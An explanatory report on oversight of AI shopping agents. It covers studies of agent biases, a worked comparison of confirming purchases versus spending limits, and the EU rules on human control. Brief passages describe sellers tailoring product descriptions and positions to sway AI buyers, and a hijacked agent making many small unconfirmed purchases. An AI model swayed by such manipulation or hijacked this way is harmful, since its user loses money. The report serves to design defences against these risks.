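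When the agents were given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to write their own ordinary searches, the leading companies' models still did better than always choosing the cheapest business with the right items.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a good offer. An agent that may buy from "any shop" faces the same kind of long list.

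Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to see which changes affected an agent's choices. All the models favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. They avoided products marked as sponsored and were drawn to those the shop endorsed. A seller could gain a substantial share of the market by making small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers.

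Newer models didn't always do better in these tests. GPT-5's results fell far more than the older GPT-4o's as the list of businesses grew, but Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of what it could do. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are much more capable, so the percentages don't show how often today's agents err. The preference for early offers and prominent positions is worth testing in each new model, because sellers can exploit it.

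A better model seems to get its user better deals. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees, resulting in 186 deals. In some runs, half the participants had a stronger model and half a smaller one. The stronger model got better prices, but people with the smaller one rated their deals about as fair. If users can't tell when they have paid too much, reviewing purchases afterwards won't protect them from overpaying.

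### Forty purchases a month

Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month, and 30 of them cost €50 or less and come from shops the user already knows. The user can confirm all 40, or only the ten that cost more than €50 or come from a new seller.

Suppose also that the agent gets four purchases wrong: one of the routine ones, costing €20, and three of the other ten, costing €80 each, for a total of €260. Checking a purchase carefully takes 30 seconds, and the user is willing to spend five minutes a month on it. The rates at which the user notices mistakes are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-off.

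| | Confirm all 40 | Confirm only the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for careful reading | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time available for each request | 7.5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Chance of noticing a mistake | 25% | 80% |
| Expected value of mistakes caught | €65 | €192 |
| Expected loss | €195 | €68 |

Asking less often prevents more loss here, even though nobody checks the €20 mistake. Confirming everything would prevent more loss only if the user still noticed more than about 74% of mistakes (192 ÷ 260) when asked 40 times.

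The result depends on whether the rule picks out the risky purchases. If the four mistakes cost €40 each and fell evenly across all 40 purchases, only one would be among the ten. The user would then catch €32 worth of mistakes on average by confirming ten purchases and €40 worth by confirming all of them. A criminal who knew the rule could keep each purchase below its threshold. Thirty unchecked purchases of €50 come to €1,500, and the rule wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from making a hundred. The rule therefore needs a monthly limit on unconfirmed spending, perhaps €600, which the payment system enforces.

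### Confirmation, limits and refunds compared

Confirming each purchase makes most sense when purchases are rare, expensive or hard to reverse. When purchases are frequent, each request makes the next one a little easier to ignore, and some purchases the user wants will fail at the confirmation step.

Limits don't depend on a person's attention, and fraud figures partly support one kind, the list of trusted payees. In the second half of 2024, about 0.02% of the value of remote card payments made under the trusted-payee exemption was fraudulent, against 0.091% for all remote card payments over the year. But the rate under the exemption was 0.19% two years earlier, and for bank transfers the EBA and ECB found more fraud with trusted payees than average. Limits also don't correct an agent's preference for the first offer.

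Refunds and returns help only with mistakes the user notices, such as shoes in the wrong size. Someone who has overpaid by €10 may never find out.

For everyday shopping, the evidence favours a low spending limit, confirmation for unusual purchases, and easy returns. A strong identity check when the user connects the card would keep out most impostors, and asking for few confirmations would let the user focus on the decisions where attention is likely to matter. Researchers still need to test this with real shoppers, ideally by planting a few bad purchases among the requests and counting how many people approve them.

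Two EU rules on human control also do not generally require a person to approve each act, and neither is aimed at an agent making everyday purchases for its user. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where an exception based on a contract or explicit consent applies, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, so a human may become involved only afterwards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively, recognise their own tendency to over-rely on them, and stop them. It generally requires at least two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric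 identification.
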